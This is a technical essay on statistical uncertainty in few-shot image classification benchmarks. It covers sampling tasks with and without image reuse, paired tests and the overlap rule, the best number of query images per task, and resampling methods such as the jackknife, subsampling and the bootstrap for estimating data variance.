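- On MSCOCO, the widths imply about 900 tasks, by the same calculation as for Quickdraw, although there are enough images for 1,515. A program that stops with tens of thousands of images left in fewer than five large classes would produce this gap.

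### Two versions of the code

The two evaluations also used different versions of the code. Lafargue and colleagues changed the sampler to draw only without replacement, and used the original 2023 version to sample with replacement. Any other difference between the versions could have changed the averages.

Meta-Dataset's example code did not shuffle the images within each class, according to the bug report *No shuffling of examples in introduction notebook*. This particularly affected Traffic Signs, whose photographs were stored in runs of 30 successive video frames of the same physical sign. Without shuffling, support and query images were often nearly identical, and scores came out too high. In *shuffle buffer issue*, a developer also reported inflated results on Traffic Signs and a couple of other datasets when using another program for reading Meta-Dataset. Traffic Signs results submitted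 to the *Meta-Dataset* leaderboard should now use shuffled images.

The page for the original 2023 code, *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again* (Frankluox, 2023), lists the datasets on which this fault strongly affects results: ImageNet, Aircraft, Traffic Signs, MSCOCO and Fungi. Apart from ImageNet, which the experiment left out, these are exactly the datasets on which the averages of both models moved by more than 3.5 points. This match makes the code a plausible cause of those changes.

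The direction of the shifts is harder to reconcile with this explanation. If the new sampler had failed to shuffle, the Traffic Signs scores without reuse would have been too high, but they are lower than the scores with reuse. The fault would therefore have to be in the evaluation with reuse. However, Frankluox states that the original code solves the problem by drawing at random from all images for every task.

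An outside comparison gives mixed results. In 2023, Luo and colleagues tested five versions of DINO on the same datasets, reusing images and using a simpler classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class average. The table compares their range of scores with the DINO scores for logistic regression from Lafargue and colleagues' experiment. Lafargue and colleagues don't specify which version of DINO they used.

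| Dataset | Five DINO versions, 2023 | DINO with reuse | DINO without reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fungi | 75.5 to 80.1 | 77.3 | 81.6 |
| MSCOCO | 72.4 to 79.0 | 76.1 | 72.0 |
| Traffic Signs | 74.8 to 80.5 | 83.6 | 75.6 |

On Fungi and MSCOCO, the scores with reuse fall within the earlier range and the scores without reuse fall just outside it, as expected if using up the images in classes of unequal size had changed the estimand. On Traffic Signs, the score with reuse is instead unusually high. The choice of classifier doesn't fully explain this, since logistic regression scored only about 1.8 points higher than the nearest-average method in a related comparison by Lafargue and colleagues on that dataset. An unshuffled evaluation with reuse would also raise the score, so both causes may have contributed on Traffic Signs.

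A single rerun could show whether unequal class sizes or the code caused the gap between the averages. An evaluator would cut every class to the same number of images, then run both samplers with one version of the code. If the averages then agreed, unequal classes would be the cause, while a gap too large for chance would suggest a problem in the code. Without this check, 77.02 ± 0.92 can't be used as an open interval for the quantity that 82.99 ± 0.87 estimates, because the two scores may describe different mixtures of signs.

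## Does comparing methods on the same tasks recover the lost precision?

Using each image only once leaves few tasks and therefore wide intervals. But benchmark users often care more about the difference between two methods than about either score, and that difference can be estimated more precisely when both methods are tested on the same tasks. Lafargue and colleagues found that these paired comparisons recovered many of the conclusions lost with open intervals, but few on the smallest datasets.

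### Why shared difficulty cancels

Let Aₜ and Bₜ be the accuracies of two methods on task t. A paired comparison computes the difference Aₜ − Bₜ for each task and treats these differences as the data. Their mean equals the difference between the two average scores, so pairing leaves the estimated gap unchanged and affects only its standard error. For any two quantities,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

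The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when both methods tend to score high on the same tasks and low on the same tasks. Dividing the variance by the number of tasks and taking the square root gives the paired standard error. Miller expresses it through the standard errors of the two separate scores and the correlation r between them:

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 r SE_A SE_B).

If both scores have the same standard error, SE, the standard error of their difference is SE × √(2(1 − r)). When r = 0, this is the unpaired formula.

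The accuracies are correlated because some tasks are hard for almost any method, such as those with five similar bird species or blurred support images. Suppose each method's accuracy on a task is the sum of the method's average, a task effect common to both methods, and a remainder specific to the method. Subtracting one accuracy from the other removes the common effect, which accounts for a share r of the variance in each accuracy.

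Arnold, Dhillon and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Sampling over Episode Difficulty*, measured how closely models agree on which tasks are hard. They ranked 10,000 miniImageNet tasks by each model's loss, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the correct answers. The rankings from any two of four training algorithms had a correlation above 0.65. Between two network architectures, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.72.

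Lafargue and colleagues found a correlation of 0.675 between the accuracies of two methods on Traffic Signs. With that correlation, the paired standard error is √(1 − 0.675) ≈ 57% of the unpaired one. An unpaired comparison would need about three times as many tasks to reach the same precision.

### The overlap rule and two proper tests

Part of the improvement that Lafargue and colleagues credit to pairing arises because their rule for unpaired comparisons is much stricter than a 5% test. They call one method better only if the two 95% intervals don't overlap. They reason that each true score has a 97.5% chance of lying on the correct side of the end of its interval nearest the other interval, so both do with a probability of 0.975², or 95.1%. But this is only a lower bound on the chance that the order is right.

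When two scores have equal standard errors, their 95% confidence intervals stop overlapping once the scores differ by more than 1.96 + 1.96 = 3.92 standard errors. The threshold for an unpaired test is 1.96 × √2 = 2.77 standard errors, because the standard error of a difference between independent scores is √2 times that of one score. If the scores have a correlation of 0.675, the threshold for a paired test is 1.96 × √0.65 = 1.58 standard errors.

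The table applies all three rules to two methods, each with an interval of ± 0.92 points, the interval for CLIP with logistic regression on Traffic Signs without reuse. The last column assumes that both methods were tested on the same tasks, with a correlation of 0.675.

| Rule | Gap required (standard errors of one score) | Gap required (points) | Chance of detecting a true difference of 1.06 points |
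|---|---|---|---|
| The 95% intervals don't overlap | 3.92 | 1.84 | 2% |
| Unpaired test | 2.77 | 1.30 | 26% |
| Paired test | 1.58 | 0.74 | 80% |

Replacing the overlap rule with a paired test makes the required gap 2.5 times smaller. Dropping the overlap rule accounts for a factor of 1.41, even without pairing, and pairing accounts for the remaining factor of 1.75.

Statisticians have long known that the overlap rule is strict. MacGregor-Fors and Payton (2013), in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, simulated pairs of samples from the same population, so that any difference was due to chance. In a typical setting, the 95% intervals did not overlap in only 0.5% of 10,000 trials. The 84% intervals did not overlap in 4.6% of trials, so a reader comparing independent scores by eye at the 5% level needs 84% intervals. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*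 lists the belief that overlapping intervals imply no significant difference among common errors.

In some published few-shot comparisons, the two intervals overlap even though an unpaired test would find a difference. On Traffic Signs without reuse, CLIP with fine-tuning scored 76.69 ± 0.96 and DINO with fine-tuning scored 74.93 ± 1.23. The gap of 1.76 points is less than the 2.19 required by the overlap rule but more than the 1.56 required by an unpaired test. Lafargue and colleagues list this comparison as one that only the paired test could decide. Of the 19 comparisons that became conclusive with pairing and for which they give both intervals, six would have passed an unpaired test.

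The other 13 did need pairing, and some imply correlations well above 0.675. On the bird photographs, DINO scored 2.2 points lower with fine-tuning than with logistic regression, and the separate intervals were ± 4.64 and ± 4.03. This gap was significant in the paired test, so the correlation must have been at least 0.88. Methods that share an image model apparently do worse on much the same tasks.

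### The 135 comparisons

Lafargue and colleagues adapted the two image models, CLIP and DINO, to each task in three ways: logistic regression, fine-tuning and nearest-centroid (nearest-average) classification. The six combinations form 15 pairs, which gives 135 comparisons over nine datasets.

| Tasks | Rule | Conclusive comparisons out of 135 |
|---|---|---|
| With reuse of images | Intervals don't overlap | 114 |
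| Without reuse | Intervals don't overlap | 57 |
| Without reuse | Paired test | 94 |

In 27 cases, a difference that was significant with reuse became inconclusive without it and significant again with pairing. In 12 cases, according to the paper, the paired test did not confirm the original conclusion.

These numbers are inconsistent. At most 57 of the 114 original verdicts can have survived the overlap rule without reuse, and pairing restored 27 more, which leaves at least 30 unconfirmed, not 12. The counts may come from different sets of results, because the accompanying chart, according to its caption, omits Omniglot and covers tasks with one, five and ten support images per class. The totals of 57 and 94 are, however, compatible with the paper's detailed table of verdicts, which covers 81 of the 135 comparisons.

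The drop from 114 to 94 significant differences also understates the loss of certainty, because the two counts use different rules. A paired test on the tasks with reuse would probably have found more than 114.

### Fine-tuning against cheaper methods

Fine-tuning updates the whole image model for every task, so it takes far more computation than the other two methods. Lafargue and colleagues made 36 comparisons between fine-tuning and those methods, using the same image model. In the paired tests, fine-tuning was significantly better in four and significantly worse in 14. The other 18 were inconclusive, which doesn't show that the methods are equally good. They conclude that fine-tuning isn't particularly worthwhile, but caution that its results depend on settings such as the learning rate.

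The overlap rule decided only one of these 36 comparisons, and the paired tests decided 18. The paired tests decided 15 of the 20 comparisons on the five larger datasets, but only three of the 16 on the four smallest.

Pairing can't make up for so few tasks. It gives the precision of about three times as many tasks at a correlation of 0.675, and about eight times as many at 0.88, but avoiding reuse cuts the texture photographs from 600 tasks to seven, a factor of 86. With so few differences, the test also depends heavily on their distribution. Evalstats, a program for analysing AI evaluations that Arawjo (2026) presents in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. It would report none for the textures, flowers and aircraft, but would for the birds, which have exactly 15 tasks.

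Paired intervals can also become too narrow when both methods are nearly perfect. With the newer image model DINOv2 and one support image per class, fine-tuning and logistic regression had the same accuracy on every bird task, so the published difference is 0.000 ± 0.000. The formula estimates error from how much the difference varies across tasks, and here it did not vary. But no finite set of tasks can establish that two methods will never differ on new photographs.

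### The reversal on Traffic Signs

One comparison, on Traffic Signs, changed direction. With reuse, DINO with fine-tuning scored significantly higher than CLIP with nearest-centroid classification. Without reuse, the two methods' separate intervals overlapped, but CLIP scored significantly higher in the paired test. Lafargue and colleagues take this to mean that a method can perform better on a particular dataset but worse on the distribution the data came from.

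The order reversed because DINO's average fell further than CLIP's between the two evaluations. With fine-tuning, DINO lost 9.3 points and CLIP 7.0, so DINO went from 0.6 points ahead to 1.8 behind. With logistic regression, it went from 0.6 ahead to 1.4 behind. A dataset that favours DINO can't explain the reversal, since both evaluations drew on the same photographs. Pairing can't explain it either, since it doesn't change the estimated gap.

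A change of estimand could produce this result. Stallkamp et al. (2011), who introduced the traffic-sign dataset, describe 43 classes with unequal frequencies. Using up the images therefore gives the common signs extra weight. In the earlier example of ten sign types, 45 of the 55 tasks contained the same five common ones. Suppose DINO leads by 1.5 points over random sets of five types but trails by 2.5 on the common five. With reuse, it leads by 1.5 points. Without reuse, the average difference is

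(10 × 1.5 + 45 × (−2.5)) / 55 = −1.8,

and CLIP appears to be better. Each result would be correct for its own mixture of signs. The different versions of the code are another possible cause. Neither explanation involves traffic signs outside the dataset.

### Paired tests on reused images

A paired interval can also be closed or open. Over T tasks that reuse images, the variance of the mean difference has the same form as that of a single score,

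τ_Δ² + σ_Δ²/T,

where τ_Δ² is the data variance of the difference and σ_Δ² its resampling variance. A paired test on reused images estimates only the second term.

Pairing reduces both terms. If the photographs are sharper overall, both methods benefit and the effect cancels, but an effect remains if the photographs suit one method better than the other.

In the earlier texture example, task accuracies had a standard deviation of 6.5 points, and the data were assumed to add a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the two methods' task accuracies and dataset averages both have a correlation of 0.675, the paired interval from 600 tasks is ± 0.42 points, but including the data variance would widen it to ± 2.4. The reported interval is therefore too narrow by a factor of almost six, the same as for a single score. Even if the correlation between dataset averages were 0.95, the full interval would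 be ± 1.0.

*Few and Fewer* (2024), a paper on adapting image models to few-shot tasks, draws 600 tasks per dataset, gives every method the same ones, and uses paired trials to compute intervals for the improvement over a baseline. This is a sound way to compare methods on the existing images. But one of its datasets, DTD, has only 5,640 photographs, and 600 tasks with five classes and five support images per class need 15,000 support images alone. Images must therefore repeat across the DTD tasks, which makes the intervals for those tasks closed.

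### Publishing scores for each task

Two published averages with their intervals are enough for an unpaired test, but a paired test also requires the correlation between the two methods' scores on each task. Miller recommends that reports comparing models include the differences between them, with standard errors, and the correlations. This helps readers compare the models in the report, but not someone with a new method, whose correlation with the old ones nobody has measured.

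To run a paired test, researchers need the old methods' accuracy on every task and a way to recreate the tasks. Lafargue and colleagues describe this as a practical drawback of paired tests, and they released the code, random seeds, task descriptions and accuracies for their own benchmark. A seed alone is less useful, because it reproduces the tasks only with the same sampling code, and researchers would have to run every old method again. If only average accuracies are available, the unpaired test is a cautious substitute, because the methods' accuracies on the same tasks are rarely negatively correlated.

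### Many comparisons at once

At the 5% significance level, two equally good methods will appear to differ one time in 20. If none of the 135 comparisons involved a real difference, about seven would be significant by chance. Among the 36 comparisons involving fine-tuning, chance would produce about one significant win and one significant loss. The 14 losses far exceed that, but there were only four wins, so each win is weaker evidence of a real difference.

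Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, extends the paired test to any number of models. The method, repeated-measures analysis of variance (ANOVA), describes each score as

score = overall average + model effect + question effect + remainder.

Repeated-measures ANOVA estimates each question's effect on the scores, removes it, and tests whether the models differ by more than the remaining variation would explain. With two models, it is equivalent to the paired test. In few-shot evaluation, tasks would take the place of questions. If those tasks reuse images, the ANOVA would again be closed, meaning that it would account for the random sampling of tasks from the dataset but not for the sampling of the dataset itself.

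A significant result means only that at least one model differs from the others. To find out which, evaluators compare the models in pairs and correct for the number of tests. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons.

Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions, 2,000 times. Uncorrected tests of the six pairs produced at least one false difference in 19.2% of the simulations, compared with 4.2% for the Bonferroni correction and 5.2% for ANOVA. The uncorrected rate would have been about 26% if the six tests were independent, but their results are correlated because the pairs have models in common.

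The correction also mattered on real data. Six language models answered 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark covering 14 subject areas. Paired tests found significant differences in five of the 15 model pairs, and three remained significant after correction. A related method, which treats questions and subjects as random effects, found only two of those three significant. The third pair had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the threshold of 0.0033, so whether it counted as significant depended on which of two defensible methods the analyst chose.

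Arawjo notes that evaluators often use the Bonferroni correction even though comparisons on shared items are strongly dependent. Evalstats instead reports intervals for all pairwise differences, widened to account for the number of comparisons, and gives the same rank to models it can't separate.

Even a Bonferroni correction would be less strict than the overlap rule in the few-shot experiment. For 135 comparisons, it raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 3.56. At a correlation of 0.675, a paired test would then require a gap of 2.9 standard errors, compared with the 3.92 needed for two intervals not to overlap.

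## How can an interval reflect the data without wasting them?

Pairing recovers only some of the precision lost by using each image once. An evaluator can recover more by changing the size of the tasks, or by returning to the average over reused images and estimating its error differently.

### How many query images per task

A few-shot task takes K(S + Q) images, where K is the number of classes, S the number of support images per class and Q the number of query images per class. Without reuse, a dataset of C classes with N images each therefore provides about

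T = NC / (K(S + Q))

tasks. Fewer queries per task mean more tasks, but the accuracy on each task is then noisier. Lafargue and colleagues work out the best compromise.

Even with unlimited queries, a method's accuracy would vary from task to task. Let α be the variance of that accuracy. A limited number of queries adds scoring noise, because a task may happen to include easy or hard query images. The variance of this noise is w/Q, where w is the average of μ(1 − μ) divided by K, and μ is the chance that the method correctly labels a random query from a given class. The accuracy on one task then has the variance

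Var(A) = α + w/Q.

Dividing by the number of tasks gives

Var(Ā) = (K/NC)(S + Q)(α + w/Q) = (K/NC)(αQ + β/Q + γ),

with β = Sw and γ = Sα + w. The term αQ grows with the number of queries because there are fewer tasks to average over. The term β/Q shrinks because each task is scored more precisely. Their sum is smallest where α = β/Q², so the optimal number of queries is

Q* = √(β/α) = √(Sw/α).

The size of the dataset cancels out. Lafargue and colleagues define α as a variance, so it can't be negative, and it would be zero only if all tasks were equally hard. They still treat a negative α as a separate case in which more queries always help.

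If S = 5, w = 0.028 and α = 0.0025 (a standard deviation of 5 points between tasks), then β is 0.14 and Q* is √56, or about 7.5. These values roughly suit the texture photographs, since with 15 queries they give a single task a standard deviation of 6.6 points, close to the 6.5 calculated earlier. The table shows the results of using them for the seven textures with 120 photographs each.

| Queries per class | Most tasks possible | Standard deviation of one task (points) | Standard error of the average (points) | 95% interval |
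|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 17.5 | 3.30 | ± 6.8 |
| 5 | 16 | 9.0 | 2.25 | ± 4.8 |
| 7 | 14 | 8.1 | 2.15 | ± 4.7 |
| 15 | 8 | 6.6 | 2.34 | ± 5.5 |
| 35 | 4 | 5.7 | 2.87 | ± 9.1 |

Using more tasks with seven queries per task, instead of the customary 15, lowers the standard error by only 8%. The interval shrinks by twice as much because the Student's t multiplier also falls as the number of tasks grows. On a large dataset, the gain from the multiplier disappears.

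Lafargue and colleagues also measured which number of queries gives the narrowest interval on real images. It was one query per class when tasks had one support image per class, about five with five support images, and about seven with ten. As the formula predicts, the optimum did not depend on dataset size. The increase from five to seven also fits the formula, because doubling S should multiply Q* by √2. The same rule predicts an optimum of just over two for one support image. The measured optimum of one is plausibly lower because a method that learns from a single image depends heavily on which image it gets, which raises α.

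In a simulation with two artificial classes and at least 20 support images per class, the average was most precise when all the data went into a single large task. Both classes appeared in every task, so with that many support images the tasks hardly differed and α was close to zero. This result is of little use for computing an interval, because a standard deviation can't be computed from one task. Lafargue and colleagues could measure the variance only because they generated the artificial dataset many times.

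They then built a benchmark with the measured optima. At five support images per class, its published averages imply 16 tasks for the textures (up from 7), 22 for the flowers (up from 11), 28 for the aircraft (up from 14) and 33 for the birds (up from 15). All four datasets now meet Evalstats' 15-item minimum, but the number of conclusive paired comparisons rose only from 94 to 97.

One reason is that the variance changes little near its minimum. Another may be that Lafargue and colleagues optimized Q for single scores and assumed the same value suits differences between methods. Pairing probably removes a larger share of the variation between tasks than of the scoring noise. If it removed 80% and 40%, respectively, Q* in the example would rise by a factor of √(0.6/0.2), from 7.5 to about 13. The customary 15 would then be almost optimal for paired tests.

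### When tasks cost more than images

The advice reverses when each task takes a long time to run and images can be reused. Landolsi and Kahl (2024), in *Tiny models from tiny data*, train small classifiers on synthetic pictures that a generative model makes from the support images. Preparing for one task takes 6.4 hours on a GPU, so the usual 600 tasks would take about 3,800 hours. Scoring more query images adds almost no time.

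Their formula divides the variance in the same way:

Var(Ā) = (1/T) × [a(1 − a)/q + (1 − 1/q)σₐ²],

where a is the average accuracy, q the total number of queries in a task, and σₐ² the variance between tasks, which Lafargue and colleagues call α. More queries reduce the scoring noise but can't bring the variance below σₐ²/T. Landolsi and Kahl replaced 600 tasks with 15 queries per class by 120 tasks with 595 queries per class. For one of their models on miniImageNet the formula predicts an interval of about ± 0.51 points, and they report ± 0.50.

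The extra queries explain only part of this saving. Landolsi and Kahl aimed to match the precision of an earlier method, whose accuracy had a standard deviation of 5 points between tasks. Their own method's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 2.8 points, so with 15 queries per class it would have needed about 250 tasks to reach the same precision. The extra queries roughly halved that number.

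The formula assumes that tasks are independent, which is true here only for a closed interval. Each miniImageNet class has 600 photographs, and every task uses all the photographs of its five classes. Over 120 tasks, each of the 12,000 test photographs appears about 30 times, whereas sampling without reuse would give only four tasks.

*FLEX* (2021), a few-shot benchmark for text, uses a simulation to divide a fixed computing budget between tasks and test examples. Intervals came within one percentage point of 95% coverage only with more than 60 tasks, and the final benchmark uses 90 tasks with about 470 test examples each. The simulation generates right and wrong answers from a preset accuracy, whereas tasks in the benchmark can reuse the same texts. The coverage result therefore supports the usual formula for independent tasks, but it doesn't test whether the intervals account for the choice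 of texts.

### One partition or many

If the classes are equal in size, an interval from one random division of the dataset into tasks is valid for new images from the same classes. But it is inefficient, because the average depends on that one division. An evaluator can divide the dataset again, run new tasks and average over all the partitions. With R partitions of T tasks each, the variance is

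Var(Ā) = τ² + (1/R) × [σ²/T − τ²(1 − 1/T)],

where τ² is the data variance and σ² the resampling variance of one task, as before. The bracket is the variance that comes from the choice of partition.

*A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) proves a formula of the same form for cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly split a dataset into training and test parts. Repeating the procedure divides the variance due to splitting by the number of repetitions but leaves the variance due to the data unchanged.

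In the texture example, σ is 6.5 points and τ is assumed to be 1.5. One partition into seven tasks has a standard error of 2.5 points. Averaging over ten partitions lowers it to 1.6, but more partitions cannot lower it below 1.5. Seventy tasks drawn at random with reuse would have a standard error of 1.7, slightly higher than with ten partitions because partitions use the images more evenly.

The usual formula, s/√70, understates the standard error of the improved average over all 70 tasks. It gives 0.8 points instead of the true 1.6, because tasks from different partitions share images. The evaluator could safely report the standard error of a single partition, 2.5 points, since the average over ten partitions is at least as precise, but that is much too large.

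A better estimate of τ² is the variance among tasks that share no images minus the variance among all tasks from the dataset. Xu and colleagues apply the same subtraction to random forests. *A U-statistic estimator for the variance of resampling-based error estimators* develops the idea for classifiers tested on repeated splits. It proves that an unbiased estimate exists if the dataset has at least 2g + 2 observations, where g is the number used for training. That is enough for two separate training sets, each with its own test observation. The equivalent condition for few-shot tasks is that the dataset is large enough for two tasks with no image in common, and even the texture photographs are enough for seven.

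An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. In the texture example, τ² is 2.25. With normally distributed scores, the variance calculated from seven tasks has a standard error of about 26, more than ten times τ². Averaging over many partitions reduces this error but can't remove it, because they all use the same 840 photographs. The estimate can also be negative. The paper also proves that a test based on its estimator has the correct error rate in the limit as the dataset grows and the training set stays the same size. A task that takes 100 of 840 images is some way from that limit.

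### Leaving out one image at a time

The other approaches change the set of images and measure how the average changes. *Analytic inference in finite population framework via resampling* (Conti and Di Iorio, 2018) describes the same problem in survey statistics. It distinguishes the error of sampling a finite population from the randomness of the process that generated the population. A large share of the resampling methods for surveys reproduce only the sampling error, and most of the procedures in one family the paper examines fail when used to draw conclusions about the generating process.

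The jackknife estimates the effect of each image by leaving it out. For few-shot tasks it would work as follows:

1. Draw many tasks in the usual way, and record the accuracy on each and the images it used.
2. For each image, recompute the average accuracy from the tasks that did not use it, keeping every class's share of the tasks unchanged.
3. For each class of N images, add up the squared distances of these N averages from their own mean, and multiply by (N − 1)/N.
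4. Add the results for all classes. The total estimates τ² for fixed classes.

The method being tested doesn't have to run again, because the evaluator only regroups recorded accuracies.

Leaving out an image removes both of its effects on the score. As a query image, it contributes its own right or wrong answers, and as a support image, it influences the answers for other images. O'Connell and Speiser show that both effects can matter. In their simulation, a formula that ignored each example's role in training would have missed 45% of the leading part of the variance for one accuracy measure, the Brier score.

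The jackknife needs far more than 600 tasks. Each texture photograph appears in only about 71 of them, so leaving it out changes the average partly by chance. Summed over 840 photographs, these chance changes add about 8 to the estimate of τ², whose true value in the example is 2.25. The evaluator would report a standard error of about 3.2 points instead of 1.5. The excess is inversely proportional to the number of tasks, so reducing it to a tenth of τ² would take more than 20,000 tasks. The additional tasks would make the estimated width more accurate but wouldn't reduce the true uncertainty. The evaluator could also estimate the excess and subtract it.

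A related method, the infinitesimal jackknife, is based on slightly changing an image's weight instead of removing the image. For each image, it computes the covariance across tasks between the accuracy and an indicator of whether the task used the image. It then sums the squared covariances and rescales the result. The method needs only the recorded tasks, but with too few of them it has the same upward error. Statisticians also use it for random forests.

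### Using random halves of the dataset

Subsampling removes many photographs at once. An evaluator picks 60 of the 120 photographs of each texture at random, builds tasks only from those, and computes the average accuracy. Repeating this with other random halves shows how strongly the average depends on which photographs are used.

The variance between random halves of a dataset approximates τ² directly because two factors cancel. Averaging over half as many images doubles the data variance, but random halves of the same dataset overlap, so their averages have only half the variance of averages over separately collected datasets of the same size. With another fraction, the evaluator has to rescale the variance. The approximation works best when the effects of single images roughly add up, and less well when the accuracy depends on particular combinations of images.

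Each half needs several tasks, because the result on a single task would mostly reflect that task's difficulty. With 200 halves and 600 tasks on each, the evaluator would have to run 120,000 tasks. That is feasible for a simple classifier on stored image features but not for a method that needs hours per task.

Subtraction reduces the computation required. With 20 tasks per half, the variance between the averages is about τ² + σ²/20, which is 2.25 + 2.11 in the texture example. The evaluator can estimate the second term from the variation among tasks within each half and subtract it. Two hundred halves then require 4,000 tasks and give τ with a computational error of about 0.15 points. *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (Cai, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2023) similarly uses a statistical model to reduce the computation needed to bootstrap cross-validation.

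### Bootstrapping images and the problem of duplicates

The bootstrap seems the simplest choice. It would redraw each texture's 120 photographs with replacement, build tasks from the new set, and repeat this many times. The spread of the average accuracy across these sets would be the standard error. Lafargue and colleagues suggest that a bootstrap would lead to conclusions similar to theirs, but they did not run one.

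Applied directly, this procedure leaks answers. A bootstrapped set contains some photographs twice or more, and one copy can become a support image while another becomes a query image. The method then has to classify a photograph whose label it has already seen. Any two places in the new set hold the same photograph with probability 1/N, so the chance that a query image has a copy among the S support images of its class is

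1 − (1 − 1/N)^S.

The table applies this to three datasets with equal-sized classes and five support images per class. It assumes that CLIP with logistic regression always labels a copy correctly and otherwise keeps its published accuracy.

| Dataset | Images per class | Queries with a copy in the support set | Rise in average accuracy | Published closed interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTD (textures) | 120 | 4.1% | 0.8 points | ± 0.52 |
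| Aircraft | 100 | 4.9% | 1.2 points | ± 0.85 |
| Omniglot (handwritten characters) | 20 | 22.6% | 2.1 points | ± 0.49 |

In all three cases the rise is larger than the half-width of the closed interval, so an interval taken directly from the bootstrapped averages would be too high. Using only their spread avoids part of this shift. But the spread is also distorted, because the amount of leakage varies between bootstrapped sets and easy answers hide differences between photographs.

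Duplicates within the support set lower the score, because the method learns from fewer distinct images. With 120 photographs per class, about 8% of the support sets for a class would contain a repeated image, compared with 42% for Omniglot's 20 drawings per character. Duplicates among the query images alone are harmless, because the bootstrap simulates a new dataset by giving some images more weight than others.

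Cai and colleagues avoid leakage by splitting the data first, then applying bootstrap weights separately to each part. In a few-shot version, a program would choose distinct support and query images, give each image a random weight, and use the weights both to fit the classifier and to average the query scores. O'Connell and Speiser point out that reweighting reproduces the influence of the training data only if the method responds to weighted data much as it does to new data. A small support set makes this condition hard to meet, because with five images per class, a few large weights could make the classifier depend mostly on one or two images.

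*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) uses a bootstrap that trains models on the sampled items and tests them on the items left out. For few-shot tasks, support images would come from the sampled photographs and query images from the rest. No photograph could then appear in both sets, though the support set could still contain repeats. A bootstrap leaves out about 37% of the images, or 44 photographs per texture, which is easily enough for a query set. For Omniglot it leaves out about seven drawings per character, which is too few for the customary 15 queries but enough for five.

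The remedy that needs the least computation is to resample results instead of images. *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (2017) describes a method that stores the prediction for each item when it was not in the training data, then resamples the items. The method keeps an item's predictions from different repetitions together, because an easy item tends to be easy every time. A few-shot evaluator could store the results for every query image and resample the images in the same way, without running any new tasks. This would account for the choice of query images but not for the choice of support images, which is fixed in the stored results.

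Random halves and the jackknife never duplicate an image, so they avoid the problem and are the more natural starting point for few-shot data. For a paired comparison, an evaluator can apply any of these procedures to the differences between two methods' accuracies.

### What has evidence behind it

The evidence on whether these intervals reach their nominal coverage comes mainly from ordinary cross-validation. Cai and colleagues tested their bootstrap in simulations and on data from three applications, and conclude that it gives valid intervals. O'Connell and Speiser add that it needs thousands of model fits to keep its computational error small. O'Connell and Speiser also checked their variance formula against 100,000 simulated datasets. With second-order terms included, the measured total variance was between 0.992 and 1.060 times the predicted value. This supports the division into data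 variance and splitting variance, but it doesn't test coverage, because they calculated the formula's constants from the known simulated population, and a researcher with a single dataset has to estimate them.

There is less evidence for few-shot tasks. Lafargue and colleagues compare the widths of open and closed intervals without measuring how often either contains the true average. Landolsi and Kahl compare a predicted width with an observed one. Neither paper applies the jackknife, subsampling or an image bootstrap.

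An evaluator could test the intervals' coverage directly on a large dataset such as Quickdraw. They would fix seven classes, treat all the drawings in those classes as the source, and draw 1,000 small datasets of 120 drawings per class. They would then compute each type of interval on every small dataset and count how many intervals of each type contain the method's average over the full set of drawings. With 1,000 datasets, the measured coverage of a correct 95% interval would have a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, small enough to tell 95% from 90%.

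## Do repeated data splits and training seeds hide the same variance?

Researchers also reuse data when they split one dataset into training and test parts many times, or train a model several times with different seeds. The usual intervals for both practices leave out the data variance. An evaluator can estimate this variance from the spread of scores across repeated splits, because each split tests different items, but not from the spread across seeds when the test set is fixed.

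### Repeated random splits

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 labelled items and wants to know how accurately a learning method classifies new ones. They pick 100 items at random as a test set, train on the other 900 and record the accuracy. They repeat this with new random splits of the same 1,000 items until they have J accuracies. The naive standard error of the mean accuracy is s/√J, where s is the standard deviation of the J accuracies.

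This is the few-shot formula with splits in place of tasks. It has the same fault because the splits reuse the same items. Over 100 splits, each item appears in about 10 test sets and 90 training sets.

Let v be the variance of the accuracy on one split and ρ the correlation between two splits. The variance of the mean is v[ρ + (1 − ρ)/J], but s² estimates only v(1 − ρ). The variance is therefore

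Var(mean) = v(1 − ρ) × [1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ)].

More splits shrink only the 1/J. Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed a simple stand-in for the other term:

SE = s × √(1/J + n_test/n_train).

Their correction is equivalent to setting ρ to the share of the data used for testing, here 0.1. This is exactly right if the models from different splits are so similar that each item is always classified correctly or always wrongly. Two test sets of 100 items then share ten on average, so their accuracies have a correlation of 0.1.

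The table applies both formulas to a method with an accuracy of 80%. Under the same assumption, s is about 3.8 points.

| Random 90/10 splits | Naive standard error (points) | Corrected standard error (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.20 | 1.74 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.38 | 1.32 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 1.27 | 10.6 |

With 100 splits, the naive 95% interval would contain the true accuracy only about 43% of the time. Adding more splits hardly reduces the corrected standard error, because 1,000 items can't determine an accuracy of 80% to better than about 1.3 points.

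The correction can still be too small, because ρ can be well above 0.1 if a method is sensitive to its training data. Two training sets of 900 items from the same 1,000 share about 90% of their items, so any effect of the training data on accuracy is nearly the same in every split.

### False differences between methods

The same mistake can make two equally good methods appear different. *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) examined five tests for choosing between two learning algorithms when data are scarce. Dietterich counted a false positive when a test found a difference between algorithms that would be equally accurate on average over new training sets and test items.

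The paired t-test on repeated random splits had such a high false-positive rate that Dietterich advised researchers never to use it. If the differences between two equally good methods have a correlation of 0.1 across splits, the value in the example above, a naive test on 100 splits would declare one of them better in about 57% of cases. Running more splits could push that figure towards 100%.

Dietterich also rejected a test that compares the two error rates as separate proportions. The t-test on ten-fold cross-validation, described below, had a somewhat high false-positive rate but was the best at detecting real differences.

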